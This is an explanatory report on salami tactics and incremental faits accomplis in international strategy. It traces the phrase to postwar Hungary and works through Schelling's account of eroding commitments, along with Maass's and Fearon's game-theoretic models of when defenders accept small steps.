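# Salami tactics and incremental faits accomplis in international strategy

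## What are salami tactics?

The political scientist Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, calls the US annexation of Florida "a textbook case". Between 1810 and 1819 the United States took the territory from Spain in pieces. President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in the western districts, rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge in September 1810, and a month later Madison annexed the land around it. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to deal with the Seminoles, marched into Florida with more than a thousand men and took every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. Spain had been through a civil war and faced revolts across its South American empire. It did not go to war over any of these losses, and in 1819 it ceded the whole territory.

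Salami tactics are repeated faits accomplis that add up to a large gain, each too limited to provoke major retaliation. A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or act to reverse it. The challenger is the side that wants the change, and the defender is the side that wants to keep things as they are or has promised to protect them. In this report, a "step" is one fait accompli in the series, also called a "slice" in discussions of the metaphor itself.

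### What the steps get around

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a cost if someone does it. The economist Thomas Schelling used the word compellence for threats meant to make someone do or undo something. Once an adversary has taken a step, a defender who had been trying to deter it must instead compel the adversary to reverse it. Maass quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, two scholars of crisis bargaining, on this reversal, in which "the former defender is now the potential challenger." Until September 1810, Spain had only to deter an attack on Baton Rouge. By the end of October it had to get the Americans out, which meant starting a fight that Madison had so far avoided.

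Defenders try to make their threats believable through commitments. A commitment is a promise or threat that its maker has made hard to abandon, for instance by signing a treaty or publicly staking a reputation on it, so that others expect the maker to carry it out. Every commitment has a threshold of provocation below which the defender does not act on it in practice. A treaty may cover every metre of a country's soil, but few people expect a war over one empty hillside. Salami tactics use steps that the commitment covers on paper but that the defender would not fight over.

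The gap tends to be wider under extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on an ally. The ally may care a great deal about the hillside, but the challenger knows that the guarantor, which is far away and has its own cities at risk, probably cares less.

### A joke from Budapest

The phrase comes from domestic politics. In Hungary's election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won an absolute majority and the Communists won 17 per cent. Within three years the Communists ruled alone. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi (1952), explained how to party trainees in a lecture, *How we took over Hungary*. The Communists demanded that the Smallholders throw out their "most compromised" deputies, and in March 1946, after a mass demonstration in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of them. More expulsions followed. In the winter of 1946–47 the Communists announced that they had uncovered a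 conspiracy, which led to arrests and eventually to the resignation of the Smallholder prime minister, Ferenc Nagy. In the English version of the lecture, Rákosi says, "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'".

The evidence that Rákosi invented the phrase in the late 1940s is thin, though he usually gets the credit. The lecture dates from February 1952, and the translator added the "we". Rákosi's Hungarian verb, *nevezték*, is impersonal and means roughly "people called it". *Salami and Reparations* has a closer translation, "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'". On that reading, Rákosi was repeating a nickname already in use.

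Some evidence from the time supports this. The etymologist Barry Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's entry, whose earliest quotation comes from the Latin American edition of TIME for 9 June 1947, days after Nagy fell. The magazine reported that people in Budapest were saying "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". So the salami image was in use by then, but as a joke about Rákosi. The historian Norman Stone has suggested that the inventor may have been Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-Communist politician whose party Rákosi called "treacherous" in his lecture, but the question seems to remain unsettled.

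The best-known version of the quotation is even less reliable. In April 1952 TIME quoted Rákosi as saying that he raised his demands daily by small amounts, "like cutting up a salami, thin slice after thin slice". Rákosi did describe growing demands, first for state control of the banks and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. But he used the word "salami" in a separate passage, about the expulsions, and the famous sentence appears in neither passage. The Christian Science Monitor had printed very similar words eleven days earlier, so both publications probably drew on the same press summary.

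Retellings of the lecture often omit that Rákosi did not take everything slice by slice. The Communists claimed the State Security Authority, the secret police, for themselves from its first day and refused to share posts in it with their coalition partners, which TIME called "insisting on the whole sausage". With the secret police in Communist hands and the Soviet army in the country, the Smallholders could do little about any particular slice.

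Schelling brought the idea into international strategy in the 1960s, remarking that a child must have invented it. He was describing how each superpower eroded the other's sphere of influence through intrusions that begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then grow by degrees. The phrase caught on, and people began applying it to nearly anything gradual. By 1978, it had appeared in The Times of London in a complaint about Kew Gardens closing on public holidays.

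### Four features and some awkward cases

To turn this loose usage into a concept, Maass names four features: an enduring rivalry, faits accomplis, the limited scope of each one, and the prospect of repetition.

By rivalry he means sustained competition between the same actors in the same arena, where each counts the other's gain as its own loss. Minor gains matter in a rivalry because they may lead to further ones. He therefore leaves out what he regards as isolated episodes, such as Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh. That is an odd example, since Armenia and Azerbaijan have been rivals by any ordinary measure. Presumably he means that the gain did not contribute to a wider contest for the region. If so, rivalry adds less to the definition than the other features do, because the prospect of repetition already covers most of it.

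The second feature, the fait accompli, excludes freely negotiated concessions. Thomas Jefferson's attempt to buy the Gulf coast in 1802, before anyone had seized anything, was ordinary diplomacy. The treaty of 1819 formalized the earlier steps, and it makes little sense to count it as one of them, even though Spain consented to it and got in return a fixed boundary from the Gulf to the Pacific and an American promise to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain. Spain consented only after those steps, and after John Quincy Adams, the American secretary of state, had warned the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that without an early agreement "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us".

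A fait accompli must also be deliberate. A patrol that misreads its map and strays over a border has changed something without the other side's consent, but it falls outside the definition because nobody intended the change. However, a challenger has every reason to describe a deliberate step as a mistake. Schelling described the method as "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized if one meets resistance". In 1818 President James Monroe rebuked Jackson firmly enough to persuade Onís that the general had acted without authority, and then Adams used the captured forts as leverage in the talks. A government's later actions are better evidence than its statements. If it pulls back and restores what it disturbed, the mistake may well have been real, but if it uses what it gained as leverage, it has adopted the step even if it didn't authorize it.

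Whether a move is limited in scope depends on the reaction it is expected to provoke, and only indirectly on its size. Michael Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, observes that most territorial faits accomplis since 1945 have involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or infiltration in the mountains. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was unusually large, but both Kofman and Maass count it as a classic case. Russia's leaders could be nearly certain that it would bring economic sanctions, so "major retaliation" has to mean something more severe than sanctions, though Maass draws no sharp line. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was clearly not limited in this sense. A challenger may also misjudge the threshold for major retaliation and provoke a war. Maass treats that as a failure of salami tactics, which seems right,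 since the challenger still planned to stay below the threshold.

The last element, repetition, raises the hardest questions. Maass defines salami tactics as a policy rather than an outcome, so a single seizure counts if the challenger foresaw further gains, even if the defender prevented them. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 probably does not count, because Argentina took the islands it had long claimed in a single step and had no obvious next target. Under this definition, two seizures that look identical from outside can be classified differently depending on what the leaders intended. A historian may be able to establish those intentions from the archives, but the defender has to judge without that evidence.

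Maass's definition allows for opportunism. Leaders need broad ambitions but not a schedule, and an early success may open up possibilities they had not thought of. Hungary may have been such a case. The historian Mark Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, doubts that the Communist takeovers in Eastern Europe followed a design. Hugh Seton-Watson, writing closer to the events, had seen a sequence of genuine coalition, bogus coalition and one-party regime. Mazower thinks this makes the events look tidier than they were, and that before 1947 the Soviet Union was unsure what it wanted in the region. The 1945 vote in Hungary, after all, was a humiliation for the Communists. Even so, Rákosi had a goal and took his openings as they came, which is enough to meet Maass's definition. If settlers or fishermen push a frontier outward and no government wants them to, the definition does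 not apply, because there is no policy, at least until a government decides to back them.

### Threats, single strokes and conquest

A challenger who makes a coercive threat must carry it out or back down if the other side refuses the demand. In a fait accompli, the challenger acts without making a demand, which leaves the difficult decision to the defender. Maass cites the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

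By this standard, Rákosi's original campaign in Hungary does not quite count as salami tactics. He mostly made demands, and the Smallholders expelled their own members under pressure. The phrase had changed meaning by the time strategists used it, which matters for anyone reasoning from the Hungarian case to a disputed reef.

In practice the two methods mix. Van Jackson's *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016) classifies faits accomplis as gradual or decisive, and as coercive or non-coercive. Schelling's salami tactics belong with the gradual ones. Jackson's example is North Korea's long record of small, limited attacks, each testing the alliance between the United States and South Korea without quite crossing its limits. His contrasting example is Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was completed in one step and, in his view, involved no threat.

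With a single large fait accompli like Suez, the challenger's whole gain depends on one decision by the defender. If the defender fights, the challenger may lose everything. Jackson thinks President Nasser of Egypt probably did not intend to set off the Israeli invasion that followed Suez. A series of smaller faits accomplis divides the same gain among many decisions, and the defender has little to win by fighting over any one of them.

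Conquest differs from a fait accompli. Kofman uses the term fait accompli to mean "winning without fighting", in the expectation that the opponent will not fight back. An army that sets out to occupy a whole country cannot reasonably expect that, however fast it moves. The gain also does not have to be land. Kofman's examples of great powers using faits accomplis against each other mostly involve position, such as the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and the Russian troops who occupied Pristina airport in 1999 ahead of the Kosovo peacekeeping force.

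### The quarrel over "gray zone" and "hybrid warfare"

Policy papers more often describe this behaviour using two broader terms, "gray zone" and "hybrid warfare". The gray zone is hostile activity between ordinary peacetime rivalry and open war. Hybrid warfare combines conventional and irregular operations, often with non-state fighters alongside a regular army. Critics complain that both terms are too broad, and Maass agrees that such "umbrella categories" are poorly suited to giving precise policy guidance. Election interference, a cyber attack and a new runway on a disputed reef can all count as gray-zone activity, but only the runway creates a physical change that the defender must accept or reverse. An official told only to counter gray-zone activity would therefore not know whether to station troops or secure computer networks.

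The labels did, however, point at something real. Even Maass grants that they draw attention to how heavily today's challengers rely on means short of war. Jackson is more sympathetic. As a Pentagon strategist, he found that coercive diplomacy, war planning and the design of future forces were little help in many of the situations that worried him. When he went back to the classic texts, he found that they mentioned the fait accompli mostly in passing. He suspects that "gray zone" became popular because policymakers were worried about something that nobody had properly categorised, and he still lectures on faits accomplis under that heading, as one common method among several. This is a fair defence of the term as a name for a problem, but it does not make the term more useful for choosing a response. Jackson's own remedy is to sort the cases more finely.

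Narrower terms can be misapplied too. Kofman complains that "fait accompli" has become a bogeyman in American defence planning, where people apply it to bombardment campaigns, limited nuclear strikes, and invasions of Taiwan or all three Baltic states. He thinks the mislabelling leads planners to prepare for the wrong fight. If Russia did attempt a fait accompli against a NATO member, he argues, it would more probably seize a small piece of land just over the border, perhaps a town in Estonia, or an island such as Svalbard. Against such a move he recommends something much cheaper than military superiority, similar to the small force Sweden has put on Gotland.

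## How did Schelling explain the erosion of a commitment?

Thomas Schelling explains how a challenger gets around a commitment in about three pages of *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), under the heading "Circumventing an Adversary's Commitments". The passage opens with a story about a child at the water, but most of the argument comes after it. Schelling uses the phrase "salami tactics" only twice there and does not define it.

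The chapter is about threats that a country might prefer not to carry out when the time comes. Schelling writes that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. An opponent may try to discredit such a commitment by arguing that it never really existed, or may get around it while leaving it formally intact, as salami tactics do.

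### From a vague promise to a precedent

Schelling started from the observation that most commitments are ambiguous in detail. Some are vague on purpose, as when the United States considered how to protect the Chinese Nationalists on Formosa (now usually called Taiwan), who also held Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland coast. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa itself. More often, commitments are vague because nobody could write them precisely. Even carefully drafted contracts leave areas of doubt, and so do promises to defend a border.

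This vagueness matters more because defenders are usually reluctant to carry out their threats. Schelling had explained this reluctance ten years earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A threat of war is meant to prevent an act. Once the act has happened, war can no longer prevent it and would hurt both sides, so the challenger and the defender now share an interest in concluding that the threat does not apply. Any loophole in the wording helps them do so, and a challenger who sees the loophole beforehand has less reason to believe the threat.

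Other trespasses are unmistakable but fall below the threshold, as when a few drunken foreign soldiers wander across a border. Schelling adds that the threshold is usually unclear, so a challenger has to test it to find out where it lies.

The challenger tests the commitment with a probe, such as stopping a convoy or flying over a border, which it can disown as a mistake if the other side resists. The excuse gives the defender a reason not to react and lets the challenger withdraw without appearing to back down. It also works because it is sometimes true. On the motorway across East Germany to West Berlin, an East German official might really have missed his instructions, or his vehicle might have broken down in the Western convoy's lane.

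If nobody resists, the challenger continues or enlarges the operation, and the probe becomes a precedent. Schelling compares the result to squatters' rights. The threshold has moved, because a defender who objects to the tenth overflight has to explain why the first nine were acceptable.

Schelling's last premise is that if there is "no sharp qualitative division" between a minor trespass and a major affront, an intruder can start small and increase the intrusion "by imperceptible degrees", so that no single step is the challenge that the commitment was meant to meet. He had argued elsewhere, though, that people are very good at finding such divisions.

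### The child at the water

A parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Because the word "in" is ambiguous, he can claim that he is not yet in the water, and few parents would act over wet feet alone. He is also testing the parent's reaction, since he can pull his feet out if the parent shouts.

When the parent acquiesces, the child stands up. No more of him is in the water than before, so the precedent set when he put his feet in now covers standing. Then he wades without going any deeper. This also relies on precedent, but now he is moving around while keeping the depth constant, which is presumably what the parent was watching. While the parent is deciding whether wading is different, the child goes a little deeper and argues that since he goes back and forth "it all averages out". This is gradation, because no particular centimetre puts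 him in the water. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

By then the rule the parent enforces has changed from "don't go in the water" to "don't swim out of sight", though the parent never decided to change it.

The child in Schelling's example argues about what the parent's order means and never claims to have slipped, so the method doesn't depend on the excuse of accident, though governments find that excuse useful. He also gains from the parent's hesitation, going deeper into the water while the parent thinks about each new posture. A government that needs a week of meetings to decide what kind of incident it is facing has the same problem as the parent.

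The story is a poor guide to how hard it is for a state to reverse such a step. A parent can usually wade in and carry the child out, even if it causes a scene, but a state that wants to remove foreign troops from an island may have to fight them. The parent also fails mostly through inattention and weak discipline, while a state may see exactly what is happening and still decide that this particular step is not worth a war.

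### Landlords, blockades and the Aosta Valley

Directly after discussing salami tactics, Schelling observes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force, because turning off the water and electricity works just as well and is less likely to start a fight. A blockade is similar. Very little happens on the first day and not much more on the second, and the blockading side never faces a clear moment when it has to steel itself to cause the final collapse. Much of the eventual damage comes from the other side's refusal to give in.

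Schelling's historical example is from 1945, when French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt by their allies to dislodge them as a hostile act. They intended to annex the area as a "minor frontier adjustment". Expelling them by force would have badly damaged Allied unity, and arguing with them failed. In June President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, so the French left. Truman never triggered their threat because he had not sent anyone to dislodge them.

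These methods resemble salami tactics in that the other side never reaches a point where it clearly has to carry out its own threat. But a challenger who has seized something keeps it if no one acts, while a landlord who has cut off the water gains nothing until the tenant moves out. Slow pressure is therefore a kind of compellence, a term Schelling introduces using the example of a blockade. The side applying the pressure has to start it and be able to tolerate it for as long as the other side holds out.

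The French occupation was itself a fait accompli, and Truman used slow pressure to reverse it. Defenders can evidently get around a commitment too, but few face an intruder who relies on them for supplies.

### If California, why not Texas?

A defender may reasonably ask why it should care about any one step. Schelling gives a reason earlier in *The Art of Commitment*, where he discusses what he calls the interdependence of commitments. He argues that the United States had to stay in Berlin largely because, if the Soviet leaders could scare it out, they would stop believing American threats about other places.

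He then takes this to an absurd extreme. Suppose the United States let the Soviet Union have California. It could not persuade Moscow that it would fight for Oregon, Florida or Maine, because the same principle was supposed to protect all four states. Announcing a new line at the Mississippi would be only slightly more convincing. If the Soviets then tried to take Texas and the Americans attacked in full force, the Soviets, Schelling jokes, "could sue for breach of promise", because the Americans had in effect told them that Texas was available when they gave up California.

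Schelling argued that if a defender has always claimed it would protect everything in a certain class and then yields one member, the challenger will infer that it can have the rest. If the defender stays silent at that point, it may lose more, and its silence can lead the challenger into a war that the challenger would have avoided had it understood the defender better.

A defender cannot simply declare which places belong to the class it will protect. Schelling doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan in the way it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. The commitment depends on whether the adversary expects the defender to treat the two alike, and on whether the defender knows that the adversary expects it. In a footnote, Schelling tells a story from Livy about Rome, which had failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When the Romans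 later sought new allies, the Volciani advised them to look somewhere that had not heard about Saguntum. Schelling thought that a country's reputation with its adversaries mattered most, but the Volciani, as potential allies, were also judging Rome by how it had treated Saguntum.

The California argument is hard to reconcile with the example of the child at the water. If giving up one small thing meant giving up the whole class, defenders would resist every step, and salami tactics would never work. The two are compatible only because the sides can disagree about which class a step belongs to, and because the challenger can change its account of the step. A skilful challenger gets a step accepted as an exception and later treats it as a precedent. At first, the child's bare feet do not count as being in the water, but a few minutes later they are the reason standing up is allowed.

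Schelling offers no systematic evidence that adversaries actually reason this way, and in his preface he describes his historical examples as mostly illustrative.

Schelling writes that "Salami tactics do not always work", and he mentions Cuba, where the Soviet Union went further than the United States would tolerate, and possibly the start of the Korean War. An unclear threshold is a risk for the challenger as well as an opportunity. If a defender occasionally and unpredictably responds to acts it could have ignored, loopholes in its commitments become less tempting. Schelling compares this to placing an occasional booby trap at random when one cannot afford reliable tripwires, which in strategy are small forces or devices placed so that an advance sets off a larger response.

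### Cutting up the threat

Schelling published the core of the idea a decade before *Arms and Influence*, in a 1956 essay that he reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay makes the point without the salami metaphor, in a short remark about what someone facing a threat can do. If that person can divide the forbidden act into small steps, while the other side's retaliation "comes only in the large economy size", no single step may be dramatic enough to trigger the retaliation.

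Most of the discussion around that remark is about the reverse case, in which the defender divides the threat. In Schelling's example, a foreign aid donor may threaten to end all aid if the recipient misuses any of it, but this would be so painful for both of them that the recipient may not believe it. If the donor instead threatens to cut the aid slightly for each small misuse, the recipient is more likely to believe the threat, and if it doesn't, a few cuts will convince it without much damage. The donor also has a better reason to carry out a small early punishment than a large final one, because the early punishment makes later threats more believable.

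Schelling concludes that it is unwise to define aggression by a critical amount that the defender will not tolerate, because that point may be impossible to specify clearly and a penalty for each increment may be more believable than one enormous penalty at the end. Where the harm comes all at once, the defender can penalize the preparations. Schelling suggests that a man who would kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it, even though the steps themselves do no harm. By that reasoning, the parent at the water needed a small penalty for wet feet more than a large one for swimming.

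The method works only if both the offence and the punishment can be divided, which rules out some of the most frightening threats. Both sides must also be able to see that the punishment has taken place. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without. But it had not settled the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's allotment included a reward or a penalty. Schelling notes that this made the scheme implausible. One might add that a small penalty must harm the challenger more than the step benefits it. Otherwise the challenger can accept the penalty each time and continue.

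Promises can be divided in the same way. Suppose two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million on the other's honesty, so the exchange may never begin. If they alternate in a hundred instalments of $10,000, neither has more than one instalment at risk, and both can see that cheating would end an arrangement they value. A strict game theorist would object that there is no reason to pay the last instalment and therefore, working backwards, no reason to pay any. Dividing the promise does not remove the temptation to cheat, but it lets each side test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum, which is what Schelling wanted from it.

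So division does not inherently favour the challenger. Salami tactics work best when the challenger can divide its act into pieces and the defender has only one large threat.

### Do natural stopping places defeat the argument?

Elsewhere in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argues that people in conflict tend to settle at conspicuous places. Troops who retreat as far as a river can expect the enemy to expect them to stand there. If they retreat a mile beyond it, they have no obvious place to stop. Likewise, a negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm, but if he goes to 49 the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. The defender of a conspicuous point can at least ask, "If not here, where?" Schelling concludes that limited war takes place in a "lumpy, discrete world", in which people recognize differences of kind more easily than differences of quantity.

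Schelling returned to the point in a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, parts of which appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The armies of the Second World War could observe a rule of "no gas" without negotiating it, whereas a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where, and against whom. The rule against nuclear weapons in Korea was equally simple.

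Even in a world full of landmarks, an intruder can advance by imperceptible degrees, partly because the landmarks are often far apart and slicing can go on between them. Discussing the line between the two Chinese governments, Schelling remarks that the island of Formosa is a single unit and water a conspicuous boundary, but "except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree." Quemoy made that line less neat because the Nationalists held it even though it was close to the mainland. That may help explain why Washington was so vague about defending Quemoy.

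Even a clear line may not be enough, because whoever drew it must still decide whether a violation is worth a fight. In the story of the child, the parent's order used a vague word when it could have used the sharp line between dry and wet. If the order had been "don't get wet", the child would clearly have broken it with his first move, when he put his bare feet in the water. But the parent might still have let it go, since few people would end a day out over wet feet.

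The American annexation of Florida also suggests that salami tactics can succeed without gradation, though gradation makes the challenger's work easier. The losses of Baton Rouge and Mobile were obvious, yet Spain did not go to war over either. The tactics do require a threshold below which the defender will not fight, because a defender that fought over every violation would leave no room for a series.

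Landmarks do help the defender in another way, by making a small advance more informative. An army that crosses a river where everyone expected it to stop shows that it may not stop at the next obvious place either. The defender would learn less from an equal advance across open country. This is the California argument on a smaller scale. The strip of land beyond the river may be worthless, but giving it up would suggest that the land behind it is available too.

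For this to work, both sides have to recognize the same line. Nearly all such thresholds are matters of belief and expectation, as Schelling says in the chapter that Isegoria excerpts, and one side can make those beliefs less clear. In 1960 he suggested that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome should confuse the issue by finding several definitions for every term. The "volunteers" whom communist governments sent to foreign trouble spots similarly blurred the line between intervening in a war and staying out of it.

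Once a line has been crossed, the problem of gradation returns beyond it. Schelling asks in the same chapter whether a government that allowed itself one nuclear strike on a uniquely important bridge would not find it easier to pick a second target, and then a third, each almost as compelling as the last. While a line holds, the challenger can also tell from it how far it can go without crossing, since a defender who promises to fight at a river has said very little about the land in front of it.

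## When does letting a step pass pay for the defender?

A defender who finds that the challenger has already occupied a hillside has to weigh what it would lose in a fight against what the fight might save. In an appendix to *Salami Tactics*, Maass models this choice as a mathematical game, which specifies who moves when and what each outcome is worth to each side. First the challenger either leaves things as they are or carries out a fait accompli. If it acts, the defender either accepts the result or retaliates, and the game ends.

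Maass calls the challenger the state (S) and the defender its rival (R), which explains the subscripts.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q_S, Q_R | Value of the existing state of affairs to the challenger and to the defender |
| c | Cost to the challenger of carrying out the step |
| i | Influence that the challenger gains and the defender loses by the step |
| x_S | Further gains that the challenger expects to follow |
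| x_R | Further losses that the defender expects to follow |
| r | Cost of retaliation to the defender |
| u | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger |
| v | Probability that retaliation reverses the step |
| p | Probability that the defender accepts the step |

Retaliation can include war, economic sanctions, or action against an unrelated interest of the challenger's. Maass also assumes that both sides see their contest as zero-sum, so a single number, i, can represent both one side's gain and the other's loss.

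### The defender's sum

A defender who accepts the step ends up with Q_R − i − x_R. One who retaliates pays r whatever happens, and still suffers the losses if the attempt fails, which has probability 1 − v. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

Q_R − i − x_R > Q_R − r − (1 − v)(i + x_R)

Q_R cancels. Adding i + x_R to both sides and moving r across leaves

r > v(i + x_R)

The defender should let the step pass when it would lose more by retaliating than it can expect to save. The expected saving is the chance of reversal multiplied by the present loss plus the later losses the defender foresees.

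Suppose the hillside is worth 10, and trying to retake it would mean losses of 8 with an even chance of success. If the defender expects no further encroachment, fighting saves 5 on average, less than the 8 it would lose, so it should let the hillside go, however good its legal claim. If it expects to lose another 10 later unless it retakes the hillside, fighting saves 10 on average, which is more than the 8 it would lose, so it should fight.

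### The challenger's sum

The challenger has to allow for both responses. If the defender accepts, the challenger gains i + x_S and has paid c. If the defender retaliates, the challenger also suffers u and keeps its gains only with probability 1 − v. Weighting the two outcomes by p and 1 − p and simplifying, Maass finds that the step is worth taking when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + x_S) > c + (1 − p)u

The left side is the present and future gain, reduced by the chance that retaliation comes and succeeds. The right side is the loss from taking the step plus the expected punishment.

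In the model, the challenger can work out what the defender will do, so p is either 1 or 0. If the challenger is sure the defender will acquiesce, the condition simplifies to i + x_S > c. If it is sure the defender will retaliate, it may still go ahead if (1 − v)(i + x_S) > c + u. For that, it must be likely to keep its gain and able to bear the punishment. Maass uses this reasoning to explain why Russia annexed Crimea despite near-certain sanctions.

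The model uses the challenger's estimates of all these quantities, including x_R, the defender's fear of further losses. A challenger that underestimates this fear will face unexpected retaliation.

### Five circumstances, and the size of the step

Maass uses the model to derive five conditions that favour salami tactics. Three concern the defender: retaliation would be a heavy burden (high r), it is unlikely to reverse the step (low v), and the defender fears little from what may follow (low x_R). The other two concern the challenger, who should find the step only a light burden (low c) and be able to expect further gains from it (high x_S).

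Challengers can influence most of these variables. They can raise r by threatening to hit back and by declaring a "core interest" in the place. They can lower v by changing things on the ground before the defender has decided what to do, and lower c by choosing places where the local population will help them. They can lower x_R by giving advocates of restraint in the defender's government an argument to use. Hitler justified the annexation of Austria by the principle of national self-determination, which had respectable supporters and seemed to have a natural limit. But the challenger's aims for x_S and x_R conflict, because the more it takes, and the more openly, the harder it is to persuade anyone that it has finished.

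The size of the step, i, is missing from the list, which is odd for a theory about slicing. It disappears when Maass combines the two conditions for a challenger who expects to get away with it. From i + x_S > c and r > v(i + x_R) he derives his Inequality 3:

r > v(c + x_R − x_S)

Inequality 3 follows from the two conditions but does not imply them. Suppose v = 0.5, c = 1, i = 10 and r = 3, with no future gains or losses on either side. Inequality 3 holds, because 3 exceeds 0.5. But the defender still retaliates, because it would lose 3 by doing so and save an expected 5.

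Solving each condition for i shows the error. The challenger wants a step larger than c − x_S, and the defender will accept one smaller than r/v − x_R. In the example those limits are 1 and 6, so a step of 5 would succeed, but the step of 10 is too big. Inequality 3 means only that the lower limit is below the upper one. It therefore tests whether some step could succeed, and the challenger still has to choose one of the right size. The five circumstances still apply, because each widens the range of steps that can succeed at one end or the other.

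### A prize of 100 in ten steps

Suppose the challenger wants a prize worth 100 and takes it in ten steps of 10. The defender loses 20 by retaliating, and retaliation works half the time. If the challenger tried to take everything at once, the defender would retaliate, because that would save 50 on average, more than the 20 it would lose. A step of 10, taken alone, is not worth fighting over, because retaliation would save only 5 on average. The defender's decision therefore depends on what it expects to come next.

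Let q be the defender's probability that all the remaining steps will follow, and assume for simplicity that otherwise none will. At step n there are 10 − n steps still to come, so x_R is 10q(10 − n). Retaliation pays when

20 < 0.5 × [10 + 10q(10 − n)]

which simplifies to q > 3/(10 − n).

| Step | Value at stake if the series continues | Retaliation pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
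| 2 | 90 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 8 to 10 | 30 or less | no probability is high enough |

At the first step, the defender should resist if it thinks there is more than one chance in three that the whole series is coming. By the fourth step, it should resist only if it thinks the chance is better than even. At the seventh, a defender who is certain of the plan only breaks even by fighting, and after that it gives way even if it is certain. Fighting does the defender 20 units of harm and has an even chance of success, so it makes sense only when more than 40 units are at stake, and less than that remains after the seventh step.

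The defender has the most left to protect at the start, when it has the least evidence of the challenger's intentions. Each further step should make the defender more suspicious, but it also leaves less to protect, which raises the level of suspicion needed to justify a fight. Whether the defender's suspicion, q, rises fast enough to stay above that threshold depends on how the defender interprets the pattern of steps.

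Taking smaller steps helps the challenger only slightly. If it took the same prize in twenty steps of 5, the defender would need to be 37 per cent sure of the plan, rather than 33 per cent, for resisting the first step to be worthwhile. That threshold could never pass 40 per cent, however small the steps, so a defender who is fairly sure of the plan should resist the first one. A form of retaliation in which the defender loses less makes far more difference. If the defender lost 6 by retaliating and retaliation worked equally often, resistance would be worthwhile above about 2 per cent at the first step and above 20 per cent at the ninth.

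### The option of fighting later

The example inherits two weaknesses from Maass's model. First, the user has to supply a number for x_R, although the later losses ought to depend on what both sides do at the later steps. Second, the defender gets only one chance to resist. If it lets the first step pass, the model counts all the later losses the defender expects as a result of that choice, as though it could not resist any later step.

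A real defender can wait and fight at the second step. Suppose that a second step would make the plan obvious. A defender that waits is certain to lose 10 at the first step. The second step comes with probability q, and the defender then loses 20 by fighting for an even chance of saving the remaining 90. Its expected loss is 10 + 65q. If it fights at the first step instead, its expected loss is 25 + 45q. Waiting is better unless q is above 0.75, whereas under Maass's condition the defender would fight whenever q was above a third. A defender that thinks the odds of a full series are about even is therefore right to let the first step go, provided that it does fight at the second.

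Waiting also gives the challenger time to dig in, which is not yet in the example. If the chance of reversal dropped from 50 to 30 per cent by the second step, the threshold for fighting at once would fall back to about 0.4.

The model also omits the benefit to the defender of discouraging the next step. Punishment, u, appears only in the challenger's sum, and retaliation that fails to reverse the step leaves x_R as large as before. If reversal is impossible, v is zero and retaliation is never worthwhile. Maass accepts this, remarking that punishment for its own sake may be morally satisfying but strategically counterproductive. That seems to dismiss punishment too quickly, since a challenger punished heavily for taking one island may hesitate to take the next. Schelling's argument for small early penalties relied on this effect.

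### Fearon's defender, who knows everything and still gives way

James Fearon had already built a game in which the defender can always fight later, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). Two states repeatedly divide a territory, with no fixed end. In each period the challenger imposes a division, which Fearon compares to a military grab, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly for both states and ends with one of them owning all the territory.

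The odds of winning depend on how much land each side held in the previous period, because the challenger has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. If the defender accepts that gain, the challenger will be stronger in the next period. The model therefore generates the later losses that Maass simply assumes. Both sides know all the costs and odds.

One might expect a defender with such perfect foresight to fight at once. In Fearon's equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither side would want to depart, it does not. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The challenger then takes a slice of the same size in every period until nothing remains. The size is

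c₂(1 − δ)²

where c₂ is the defender's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with the present one. Fearon measures both land and costs on a scale where the whole territory yields a benefit of 1 per period.

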